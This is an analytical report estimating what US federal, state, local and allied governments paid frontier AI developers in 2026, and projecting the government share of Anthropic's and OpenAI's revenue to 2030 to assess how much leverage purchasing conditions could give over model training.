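Under the new terms, OpenAI and Anthropic will earn more than token revenue from civilian agencies, but how much depends entirely on use. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites analysts who say that usage-based bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. An agency that gets an unexpectedly large bill can limit its staff's use the next day, and OpenAI is offering agencies spending controls for this purpose.

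Some agencies seem unwilling to give up Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services rolled out Claude to all its staff in December 2025. President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, but that October the department announced that it would pay Anthropic to continue the service without inviting other bids (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who wrote about regulation by contract, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude. The department hasn't disclosed the price, and it plans to hold an open competition later.

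According to Anthropic's announcement, the new discounts should save the government $1 billion, which allows a rough sales forecast. If the discount is 40%, the government would have to buy models worth $2.5 billion at list price, and pay $1.5 billion for them, to save that much. The announcement doesn't give a period, but if the estimate covers 27 months, the length of OpenAI's deal, the payments would be about $670 million a year. That figure includes payments by state and local governments, which get the same discount, and it may be too high because companies have an incentive to make savings sound large.

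### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff access to several developers' models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok. Most of the department has tried it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) reported more than 1.6 million users in late June, and Robles reported almost 1.7 million in Nextgov in July. *Operationalizing AI Across the DOW* (2026), an August blog post by the reseller DLT, puts the number at more than 1.7 million.

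GenAI.mil probably has more registered users than any other federal AI service, but the count doesn't show how much they use it. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole department that he expected every member to log in, so some of the 1.7 million users may have logged in once to comply. Registrations grew little from June to August, which suggests that most people who were going to sign up had done so by summer.

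The Pentagon hasn't published what it pays for the models on GenAI.mil. If it gets Gemini on terms like the 47-cent OneGov deal, more than a million users could bring Google almost nothing. If it pays by usage, as under OpenAI's new deal, revenue depends on whether staff run long automated tasks or do small jobs like shortening an email. The description of the ChatGPT version lists documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, which suggests mostly light use.

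### What Anthropic told a court

Only one frontier developer, Anthropic, has put a figure on its government business. In March 2026 the company sued to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it, and its executives filed sworn declarations about its potential losses. According to Reuters' summary, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, head of public sector Thiyagu Ramasamy wrote that Anthropic expected more than $500 million in public-sector annual recurring revenue in 2026. He expected the company to lose more than $150 million of that immediately, from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. He also wrote that the public-sector run rate had grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, and that Anthropic had projected it would reach several billion dollars within five years.

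The declarations show that direct contracts are a poor measure of government revenue. Anthropic's record lists $2 million in Pentagon obligations, yet the company expected 75 times that amount in recurring revenue from the department. Some of the difference must be money paid through cloud companies and contractors such as Palantir. Ramasamy also warned that the $500 million could shrink or disappear if defence contractors cut ties, which suggests that Anthropic counts sales through contractors in its public-sector total. The rest of the difference is probably contracts that Anthropic hadn't yet signed.

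The $500 million is probably too high to use as a federal total. It was a forecast by Anthropic, which needed to show a court that it would suffer serious harm. "Public sector" includes state and local governments, and may include foreign ones. A run rate that quadruples in a month probably started very low or depends on a few big customers. Because the $500 million was a run rate, Anthropic could have reached it in December while earning much less over the whole of 2026.

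The figure may also be too low for late 2026. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk, which is hard to reconcile with a Defense figure only slightly above $150 million. Anthropic's total revenue run rate was $19 billion in March, according to an investor quoted in the Financial Times and cited by Poulson, and about $80 billion by October. Anthropic says weekly users of its government product have risen about eightfold since February, and use across civilian federal agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. About 500 federal, state and local organisations now use Claude.

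### An estimate from users and usage

Another way to estimate federal spending is to multiply the number of users by a plausible cost per user. GenAI.mil has about 1.7 million users. OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT, though some may be state workers or Pentagon staff already included in the GenAI.mil figure. OneGov's AI deals cover 3.5 million federal employees. The number of federal employees who use a frontier model at least occasionally is therefore probably between 2 million and 3.5 million.

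The average bill per user is much less certain. OpenAI's consumer subscribers bring in about $17 a month each, and its standard government licence fee was $15. Federal staff use the models at a discount, and many use them only occasionally, so $6 a month is a reasonable middle guess for ordinary use. A small number of programmers and analysts run agents for hours at a time, and their bills could be fifty times larger. No agency has published how many such users it has, so the percentages below are guesses.

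| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal users | 2 million | 2.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Monthly bill for ordinary use | $2 | $6 | $12 |
| Users who also run agents heavily | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Extra monthly bill for each heavy user | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Total per year | $72 million | $360 million | $1.55 billion |

In the middle case, 50,000 heavy users cost as much as ordinary use by 2.5 million people, and in the high case they cost twice as much. Federal spending therefore depends more on whether agencies let software engineers and analysts run AI agents freely than on how many employees use a chatbot. Agencies are likely to be slower than private companies to allow this, because they have to approve each new tool for security.

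This method leaves out most classified use, as well as models that run inside other software without a person asking each question, such as a system that sorts benefit claims or searches intercepted messages. Metered usage accounts for 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and some of that comes from such automated systems, so the omitted spending could be as large as the spending in the table.

### The federal total

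Anthropic's court figures offer the best starting point for the middle estimate. Subtracting $150 million of lost Defense Department business from $500 million leaves $350 million. That is too high because it still includes state and local governments, but too low because Anthropic's government sales have grown quickly since March. The estimate assumes that these two errors roughly cancel out. The $350 million is also about half of the $670 million a year that Anthropic's savings claim implies, which would fit if federal agencies supplied half of its American public-sector sales.

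The middle estimate for OpenAI is $250 million. OpenAI's business revenue is about 29% of Anthropic's total revenue, so if governments accounted for the same share of each, OpenAI would have about $145 million in public-sector sales. The estimate adds about $100 million for military work that moved to OpenAI because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The estimate for Google and SpaceX combined is $100 million, mainly for GenAI.mil. This is the least reliable figure here because it depends on an unpublished Pentagon price. It excludes Google's ordinary cloud and office software and SpaceX's rocket launches.

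The low case assumes that much of Anthropic's expected business never arrived after the blacklisting, and that agencies limit their use now that they pay for it. The high case assumes that Anthropic's savings claim covers a single year, which would mean $1.5 billion in payments, and that $1 billion of this comes from federal agencies. It also assumes that OpenAI earns the same amount and that the Pentagon pays Google and SpaceX close to normal prices.

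| Federal payments per year, late-2026 pace | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 million | $350 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI | $75 million | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Google and SpaceX | $25 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Total | $200 million | $700 million | $2.5 billion |

The middle total is about twice the middle estimate from users, which is plausible if automated and classified use costs about as much as use by staff. It is also about 60 times the $11.5 million in the five direct agreements. The low case is more appropriate if Anthropic's declarations were mostly hopes. The high case depends on rapid growth in the use of agents, and there is little public evidence of that in federal agencies so far.

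The federal government spends about $140 billion a year on technology, according to Fortune, so the middle estimate is half a percent of the total. The government could pay developers several times more with little change to its overall technology budget. But the totals for calendar 2026 will be well below the table's figures, since most civilian agencies paid OpenAI and Anthropic a dollar until the autumn.

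## What allied, state and local governments pay

Allied, state and local governments probably pay frontier developers about $675 million a year, nearly as much as the US federal government does. The figure could be anywhere from $90 million to $3 billion, because only a few of these governments' contracts have a known price.

### Four kinds of government AI deal

Some government AI deals bring developers no money. A government may pay for licences or usage, sign a memorandum that doesn't commit anyone to paying, spend on chips and data centres, or give citizens and students subsidised access to a chatbot.

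LAist, a Los Angeles public radio newsroom, reports that California State University, a public university system, renewed its ChatGPT licences for 675,000 users at $13 million a year for three years. That comes to about $1.60 per user per month. The university can cancel each year with advance notice, so OpenAI can't count on the full $39 million.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 about using AI in public services. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding, and it sets no payment. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that the department had run no trials under the memorandum seven months after signing it.

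The Met Office, Britain's weather service, awarded Microsoft a £1 billion supercomputing contract in 2021. It is by far the largest contract in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*, which Piggott (2026) compiled for Tussell, a company that follows British public spending. The contract pays for computing and does not include access to a frontier model.

Malta gives residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $240, if they are registered with the country's online identity system and finish an online course (Min 2026, *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens*). Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* reports that Malta's budget provided a €100 million fund for one year, and that officials haven't explained who will pay after that. The fund could buy more than 400,000 subscriptions at the list price, enough for most of the country. OpenAI probably receives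 much less than €100 million, since many residents won't take the course and a whole country can expect a discount.

Subsidised access is the hardest kind of government spending to count, because either the government or the developer may bear the cost. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which gives secondary schools chatbots, had a budget of €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026, according to *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout*. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the state shares the cost with private companies. The programme also trains teachers, so only part of the €6 million can be government money that reaches a developer.

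### What Britain buys

British purchases are fairly easy to trace individually, because central government publishes its contracts above £12,000, but they are harder to add up. In March 2026 an MP asked for the total value of the government's AI contracts and the share that went to foreign firms. The minister, Ian Murray, referred the MP to the contract databases (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a committee of MPs, complained in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the data on digital spending were too poor for the government to make informed decisions.

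Piggott's count is the best substitute. British public bodies awarded AI contracts worth £1.18 billion in 2025 and £1.5–1.6 billion in roughly the first ten months of 2026. These are the full values of contracts that may run for several years, so annual spending is lower. The largest suppliers since 2018 include Microsoft, Palantir, the consultancy KPMG and Hochtief, a German construction company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't in the top ten, and the tenth-largest supplier won £111 million, so each must have won less than that in directly awarded contracts over nearly nine years.

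The contracts that name a frontier developer's models are small. The Ministry of Justice's contract for ChatGPT is worth £6.75 million over two years, according to a City AM report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*. *Ministry of Justice partners with OpenAI to boost AI usage* (2025) says 2,500 staff would get it. That is £1,350 per person per year, roughly ten times OpenAI's usual licence fee for American officials, so the contract probably allows for many more users or heavy use.

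Other prices come from procurement notices. Find a Tender (2026), an official database, lists the University of Kent's contract with OpenAI, and Find Tender's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025) covers the technology department's access to models through an intermediary. Contracts Finder (2026) records the Government Digital Service's purchase of coding assistants. The largest price is in Stotles' *OpenAI Sector AI Evaluation Pilot*, for a contract with Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities. Jisc was still negotiating the contract when it published the notice, which D3 Tenders' *OpenAI Sector AI Evaluation Pilot* (2026) dates to 26 August.

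| Buyer | Purchase | Published value | Rough annual rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jisc | Trial of OpenAI's products for universities | $7.56 million | £5.8 million, if it lasts a year | Stotles |
| Ministry of Justice | ChatGPT Enterprise | £6.75 million over two years | £3.4 million | Tech Policy Press |
| University of Kent | OpenAI platform for staff and students | £3.26 million before tax | £3.3 million, if it lasts a year | Find a Tender |
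| Government Digital Service | Coding assistants, through a reseller | £700,000 for six months | £1.4 million | Contracts Finder |
| Technology department | API access to several developers' models | £104,000 for a year | £0.1 million | Find a Tender |
| Buyer on a research and education framework | Gemini and Claude models, through a reseller | £503,000 over five years | £0.1 million | Stotles |

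Together these come to about £14 million a year, or $18 million at $1.30 to the pound. Universities account for roughly two thirds of that, so a purchasing condition that applied only to ministries would not cover most of the money.

The list leaves out models that public bodies get through other products. The tax authority is rolling out 29,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*). At the British list price of £277.20 a year given by Verdict, they would cost about £8 million a year, but Microsoft keeps an unknown part of that. The list also misses any cloud contract that doesn't mention AI. But some public bodies buy very little. The Scottish Government's *Chat GPT Business spend* (2025) reports no spending on that product, though the government did subscribe to other AI services.

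A reasonable middle estimate for Britain is $75 million a year, about four times the contracts in the table. The low estimate, $20 million, assumes that the table is nearly complete. The high estimate, $200 million, assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each won just under £111 million, mostly in the past three years, which would be about $145 million a year together. The remaining $55 million allows for sales through resellers and other companies' software.

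### Whether Europeans buy from their own suppliers

British politicians would like to depend less on American technology companies. Piggott finds that since 2018 British firms have won just under £2.2 billion of public AI contracts and American firms £2.28 billion. A few months earlier, the American lead was close to £1 billion. But many of these contracts are for consulting, training or buildings, where British firms have long competed well. The largest recent award without competition, for example, went to KPMG and EY to train civil servants, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026).

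Britain has also set money aside for domestic AI companies. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the whole plan at £1.1 billion. It includes a £100 million competition for start-ups, which HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced in August. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners, Arondite and Doubleword, on 2 December, and EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that they received £5.1 million between them. Arondite is adapting AI for difficult front-line conditions, and Doubleword is trying to make models cheaper to run on British machines. Neither project replaces a frontier model, so this spending hasn't yet taken much business from OpenAI or Anthropic.

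Smaller European countries have gone to American developers for chatbots to offer the public. Malta chose OpenAI, and Estonia made deals with both OpenAI and Google, according to The Innovator. Iceland's education ministry is working with Anthropic to give teachers Claude. France can more easily favour a domestic model because it has its own developer, Mistral.

### American states and cities

California now has agreements with both of the largest developers. In July, the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) announced that state departments can buy Claude at half price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced an agreement covering state and local agencies on 4 December 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (2026)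 reports that these agencies get ChatGPT Enterprise on the same terms as federal agencies, at half price with no minimum purchase. The agreement therefore guarantees OpenAI no revenue.

The state signed with OpenAI weeks after its own attorney general sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face and the company's public statements about testing. The officials who buy software evidently didn't treat the lawsuit as a reason to wait, which suggests that a state's safety concerns don't automatically affect its purchases.

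Other states have made smaller deals. Mass Insider's *Massachusetts Launches Enterprise AI Assistant Across State Government* (2026) describes a contract with OpenAI for nearly 40,000 state workers. At OpenAI's usual price of $15 a month each, licences for all of them would cost $7.2 million a year. OpenAI says Georgia's revenue department can now digitise a tax form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks. Such a job may save a lot of staff time and still cost only a few dollars in usage, which is a reason to expect modest bills even where the tools are popular.

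### What 23 million public workers could pay

OpenAI's September offer made about 23 million American public workers eligible for ChatGPT. At $15 a month, licences for all of them would cost about $4.1 billion a year:

23 million × $15 × 12 = $4.14 billion

About 3.5 million of the 23 million workers are federal, so state, local and tribal governments would pay roughly $3.5 billion of the $4.1 billion total. But OpenAI has waived the fee, and its lost income is mostly theoretical because most of these workers never had an account. Licences for the million or so government employees who already had access would have cost about $180 million a year. At the price California State University pays, licences for all 23 million workers would cost about $440 million.

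To collect $4.1 billion from usage instead, OpenAI would need the average eligible worker to use $30 of AI a month at list prices, since it charges half those prices. Many of the 23 million eligible workers are teachers, police officers and bus drivers who spend much of the day away from a computer. A few agencies running agents around the clock could raise usage income considerably, so $4.1 billion is a ceiling only on licence income. Current use still suggests far less than $4.1 billion.

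The table below uses the same method as the earlier estimate of federal spending from users and usage, and its inputs are guesses. It includes public universities. It assumes a smaller share of heavy users than the federal estimate because state and local governments employ relatively few programmers and intelligence analysts.

| State and local governments | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
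| Users | 1 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| Monthly bill for ordinary use | $2 | $5 | $8 |
| Users who also run agents heavily | 0.25% | 1% | 2% |
| Extra monthly bill for each heavy user | $200 | $300 | $400 |
| Total per year | $30 million | $288 million | $1.15 billion |

Anthropic's savings claim implies $670 million a year. If state and local governments supply half of that, the middle case may be too low, since it covers all developers and not just Anthropic. If the claim was optimistic, the middle case could be about right.

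### The total outside Washington

The remaining governments are the EU and its members, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the Gulf states. Their total is the weakest number in the table because it is extrapolated from Britain's spending and doesn't use their own contracts. The EU's economy is about five times the size of Britain's, and the other countries' economies together are about three times its size. If all of these governments spent the same share of GDP as Britain, they would pay about eight times as much as Britain does.

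Other allied governments probably spend less than Britain relative to their size. Some have domestic developers to support, and the Gulf states' largest AI projects are data centres, which bring model developers little or no government revenue. The low case assumes a quarter of the British rate, the middle case half, and the high case the full rate.

| Payments per year, late-2026 pace | Low | Middle | High |
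|---|---|---|---|
| US state and local governments | $30 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| United Kingdom | $20 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Gulf states | $40 million | $300 million | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $90 million | $675 million | $3.0 billion |

A single large national contract could change the last row substantially. If OpenAI received a quarter of Malta's fund, Malta, with about half a million people, would be paying it more than all the British buyers listed above.

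### Who could share a condition with Washington

Britain is the most plausible partner. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the American and British governments agreed that their AI testing institutes would work towards best practices in measuring models and setting standards. A rule about readable reasoning would need that kind of shared measurement. Australia comes next, since its new AI safety institute will share testing methods with the British one under an agreement described in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Canada, Japan and South Korea have similar institutes. But neither memorandum is a purchasing agreement that would commit a government to refuse to buy a model.

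At the middle estimates, these five allies pay about $165 million a year, compared with $700 million from Washington. American states and cities pay more than the five allies together, and they could join without a treaty. They already buy on terms much like the federal ones, so Washington could ask developers to meet the same condition for every public customer. But states don't always follow Washington. California chose Claude while the federal government was treating Anthropic as a security risk (The Next Web, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*, 2026). The state also sets its own purchasing rules, and a March 2026 executive order strengthened civil rights and privacy in its AI procurement (Office of the Governor of California, 2026).

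The EU would be harder to bring in. Its members sign their own contracts, so a common rule would probably need EU legislation. Europe also wants domestic suppliers, which could weaken the incentive, because a developer has less reason to change its training for a customer it expects to lose to a European rival in a few years. The Gulf states seem unlikely to join because they are competing to attract AI companies.

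A willing government would still have to decide where in its purchasing system to put the condition. In Britain, about a third of AI contracts since 2018 went through framework agreements, in which public bodies buy from a list of approved suppliers. One rule for getting on the list would therefore cover many buyers. A rule that applied only to competitive tenders would cover far fewer. Good Law Project, using data from the procurement firm Sell to State, found more than 280 AI contracts signed without competition since Labour took office in 2024. About 60% of the contracts in that dataset were small enough that the law didn't require a tender.

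## The government share now and in projections to 2030

Governments probably supply about 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue today, but the share could be from 0.2% to 4% because few governments publish what they pay. By 2030 it will probably be between 1% and 2.5%, unless government spending on AI models grows much faster than Anthropic has forecast or commercial sales collapse.

### Anthropic's share during 2026

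Anthropic told a court it had expected $500 million in public-sector recurring revenue in 2026. The simplest calculation of the government share divides that by the $14 billion total revenue run rate the company reported in February.

$0.5 billion ÷ $14 billion = 3.6%

On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) said that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The table divides the same $500 million by each of the company's later revenue totals.

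| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's annualised revenue | $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | 3.6% |
| April | $30 billion | 1.7% |
| Late May | $47 billion | 1.1% |
| Third quarter, times four | $68 billion | 0.7% |
| October (Sacra's estimate) | $80 billion | 0.6% |

The $500 million is the same in every row, so the fall in the government's share comes entirely from commercial growth. To keep a 3.6% share, the public sector would have had to pay Anthropic about $2.4 billion a year by the third quarter.

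The February figure overstates governments' share of revenue at the time, because it compares the $500 million public-sector run rate Anthropic expected to reach during 2026 with the $14 billion total run rate it already had. The public-sector run rate had just quadrupled in a month and was probably still well below $500 million. If it was $200 million, for example, governments supplied 1.4% of revenue.

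The 0.7% could be too high or too low. The $500 million was a forecast of what Anthropic would have earned without the federal ban, which presumably cost it some of that money. But civilian agencies have used Claude much more since then and now pay by usage.

### The share by developer

Estimating the government share of OpenAI's revenue, and a fuller share for Anthropic, requires dividing government purchases outside the US federal government among developers. The middle estimate for those purchases is $675 million a year. Most of the known contracts are with OpenAI, including those with California State University, Malta, Massachusetts and the largest British buyers. Anthropic's best-known deal is with California. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI gets 50% of the money, Anthropic 30%, and Google and others 20%.

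| | Government payments per year, middle estimate | Range | Total revenue, third quarter times four | Government share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $550 million | $130 million to $1.9 billion | $68 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% to 2.8% |
| OpenAI | $590 million | $120 million to $2.5 billion | $40 billion | 1.5% | 0.3% to 6.3% |
| Together | $1.14 billion | $250 million to $4.4 billion | $108 billion | 1.1% | 0.2% to 4.1% |

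The high end of each range assumes that every uncertain number is high at once, which is unlikely. The estimate for Anthropic and the 0.7% above both start from the same court declarations, so the estimate is not an independent check on that figure.

The government share of OpenAI's revenue is probably about twice Anthropic's, mostly because OpenAI's total revenue is smaller. More than half of OpenAI's government revenue comes from outside the US federal government, so a purchasing condition that only the federal government enforced would put about $250 million at risk, or 0.6% of its total revenue.

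OpenAI's government share may be rising, because federal agencies have started paying for usage while the company's total revenue has reportedly been almost flat. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. The data vendor TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates $56 billion, with growth of only 1.9% in nearly eight weeks. At $50 billion, the middle estimate of OpenAI's government share is 1.2%. This is lower than the table's 1.5% only because the run rate is higher than the third quarter's average pace.

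Google and SpaceX are missing from the table because neither publishes what it earns from selling models. They and smaller developers account for about $235 million of the $1.4 billion that governments pay in the middle estimates.

### SpaceX and Palantir

SpaceX and Palantir depend on governments far more than Anthropic and OpenAI do. US agencies provided a fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*. That is about $3.7 billion, more than five times what the federal government probably pays all frontier developers for their models.

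The government's one-fifth share of SpaceX's revenue is a poor guide to how much its AI unit earns from government. According to Washington Technology, the government work described in the prospectus is mostly rocket launches and Starshield, a satellite network for military and other government users. SpaceX's total revenue also includes xAI and the social network X, which joined the company in February 2026 and whose past results it added to its own. If none of the AI segment's $3.2 billion came from government, agencies would have supplied 24% of the revenue from rockets and satellites. The government share can also change when agencies' purchases don't. A full year of Anthropic's rent for computing, at $1.25 billion a month, would cut it from a fifth to about a ninth.

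The government's share of revenue could be higher for Grok than for Claude or ChatGPT, because Grok's total sales are much smaller. SpaceX doesn't publish what the Pentagon pays for Grok or what its other sales come to. As a hypothetical example, if the Pentagon paid $50 million a year and all other sales came to $950 million, the government would supply 5% of Grok's revenue.

The US government would find it hard to influence how SpaceX trains Grok by threatening to stop buying its launches, because it can't easily buy them elsewhere. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch programme, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station.

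Palantir is a closer comparison because it sells software that uses frontier models. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.313 billion, including $1.168 billion from commercial customers, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. The remaining $1.145 billion, or 49.5%, came from governments. The US government paid about $950 million, a pace of $3.8 billion a year.

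Palantir's government share is falling, like Anthropic's, because commercial revenue is growing faster than government revenue. The growth rates in the Chinese report imply that Palantir's government revenue rose by about 80% in a year, while the government share of its total fell from about 54%. Commercial revenue more than doubled. Dina (2026) reports in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* that this was the first quarter in which American companies paid Palantir more than the US government did. Since Palantir began with government customers and is still shifting towards commercial ones, Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to move the other way without a large change in the market.

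### How much Anthropic might earn by 2030

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, published a range of revenue scenarios in June 2026. His most quoted range, $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, is what Anthropic would have to earn to justify the $965 billion at which investors then valued it. It isn't a prediction. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, works backwards from that price in two steps:

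1. Investors want a return of 12% a year, and after 2030 the company's cash flow grows by 3% a year. To be worth $965 billion on those terms, Anthropic would have to generate $120 billion to $135 billion of spare cash in 2030.
2. A mature company with Anthropic's costs might keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as spare cash. Dividing $120 billion by 35% gives about $345 billion of revenue, and dividing $135 billion by 30% gives $450 billion.

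Rolfes's own base case is lower, at $250 billion to $350 billion. His pessimistic case is $150 billion to $200 billion and his optimistic one $400 billion to $500 billion.

These figures are already out of date. In June Rolfes expected Anthropic to record $35 billion to $44 billion of revenue in 2026. By the end of September it had recorded $33 billion, and it will reach about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. Growing from the third quarter's pace to $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 would take growth of 50% to 60% a year for four years. Investors have also become more optimistic. Landymore reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By the same arithmetic, that valuation would require roughly $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030.

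There are good reasons to doubt that growth will last, however. Anthropic's sales were already growing much more slowly by the third quarter. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview published before the company's prospectus, Rolfes says that Anthropic's July run rate of more than $65 billion was a third of what the company projected for 2028, which implies a projection of about $195 billion.

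### How much governments might pay by 2030

Anthropic has made the only public forecast of a frontier developer's government sales. It told the court it expected "multiple billions" within five years, or by about early 2031. It gave no exact figure, so the table compares Rolfes's scenarios with an illustrative range of $3 billion to $9 billion.

| Scenario for 2030 | Anthropic's revenue | Share if governments pay $3 billion | Share if governments pay $9 billion |
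|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $150–200 billion | 1.5–2.0% | 4.5–6.0% |
| Base | $250–350 billion | 0.9–1.2% | 2.6–3.6% |
| Needed to justify $965 billion | $345–450 billion | 0.7–0.9% | 2.0–2.6% |
| Optimistic | $400–500 billion | 0.6–0.8% | 1.8–2.3% |

If Anthropic earns what its June investors needed, governments' share of its revenue will be between 0.7% and 2.6% (third row), or from about what it is now to about three times that. The 6% in the first row is unlikely, because it requires government sales to do as well as Anthropic could have hoped while sales to companies fall far short of expectations.

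Government revenue would have to grow 43% a year to rise from $500 million to $3 billion in five years, and 78% a year to reach $9 billion. Anthropic's total revenue would need to grow 50% to 60% a year to justify the June valuation, so the company doesn't clearly expect government revenue to grow faster than the rest. The government forecast also dates from before the ban.

If government payments to both developers grew at those two rates for four years, they would rise from $1.14 billion today to about $5 billion or $12 billion in 2030. OpenAI's revenue is now 59% of Anthropic's. If that ratio holds, Rolfes's scenarios imply combined revenue of about $250 billion in the pessimistic case, $500 billion in the base case, and $700 billion at the top of the range needed to justify the June valuation.

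| Governments' total payments to both developers in 2030 | Share of $250 billion | Share of $500 billion | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| $12 billion | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| $50 billion | 20% | 10% | 7% |

No public evidence suggests payments as large as those in the last row. The closest thing to an official forecast is the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request, in which most of the AI money would go to drones and computing.

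### What a 10% share would cost

Suppose that governments wanted to supply 10% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue today. Their purchases would also raise the total, so they would have to pay one ninth of what all other customers pay:

($108 billion − $1.1 billion) ÷ 9 = about $11.9 billion a year

This is more than ten times the current estimate and about three times what the US government now pays Palantir. For Anthropic alone, supplying 10% of revenue would cost the government $7.5 billion a year, more than three times what its five largest customers each spend on average.

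Paying the whole $11.9 billion would take 8.5% of the federal government's $140 billion technology budget, compared with about half a percent now. The government could find the money if it badly wanted to, but the same budget has to pay for all its other computers, networks and software, and agencies would need something useful to do with ten times as much AI.

A 10% share would cost much more by 2030. In the base case, with revenue of $500 billion, it would cost $50 billion, or 36% of today's federal technology budget. If that budget grew by 5% a year, to about $170 billion, the share would still take up 29% of it. The cost would be $25 billion in the pessimistic case and $70 billion, half of today's budget, if revenue reached $700 billion. If allied, state and local governments kept paying about half of the total, as they do now, the federal government would pay $25 billion in the base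 case, about 40 times what it pays Anthropic and OpenAI today.

The cost of influencing training through government purchases rises with every year of commercial growth, so a government that wants this influence would get more for its money by buying early. However, the models it bought would be less useful than later ones.

### What could raise the share

Defence spending could raise the share most directly. The Pentagon wants $46 billion for its "sovereign AI arsenal". If Congress approved the money and a tenth of it reached Anthropic and OpenAI in a single year, that $4.6 billion would raise the government share of their revenue from 1.1% to about 5%. A tenth is a generous guess, since most of the money seems to be for computing.

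Rules on who may use the strongest models could also make governments more important as customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic told investors that something similar could happen again. A more lasting rule might allow sales only to approved users, such as government agencies and a few contractors.

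Even a fairly severe rule of that kind wouldn't raise the overall government share by much. If Anthropic and OpenAI lost 30% of their commercial revenue and governments doubled their purchases, the share would be about 3%. The effect on a single model could be much larger. If Anthropic sold its most powerful model only to approved users, for $2 billion a year, and government agencies paid half, their $1 billion would be only 1.5% of Anthropic's current revenue. But the agencies would have real influence over how Anthropic trained that model, which would probably be the one whose scheming would do the most harm, and much less influence over the models Anthropic sells to everyone else.

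A commercial slump would raise the government share even if governments spent no more. Companies were already worried about the cost of AI when Anthropic first filed to go public. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spend on Claude. Uber was reportedly shocked by its bill, according to Rolfes. Landymore reports that OpenAI insiders attribute the company's flat revenue since September to customers not increasing their spending.

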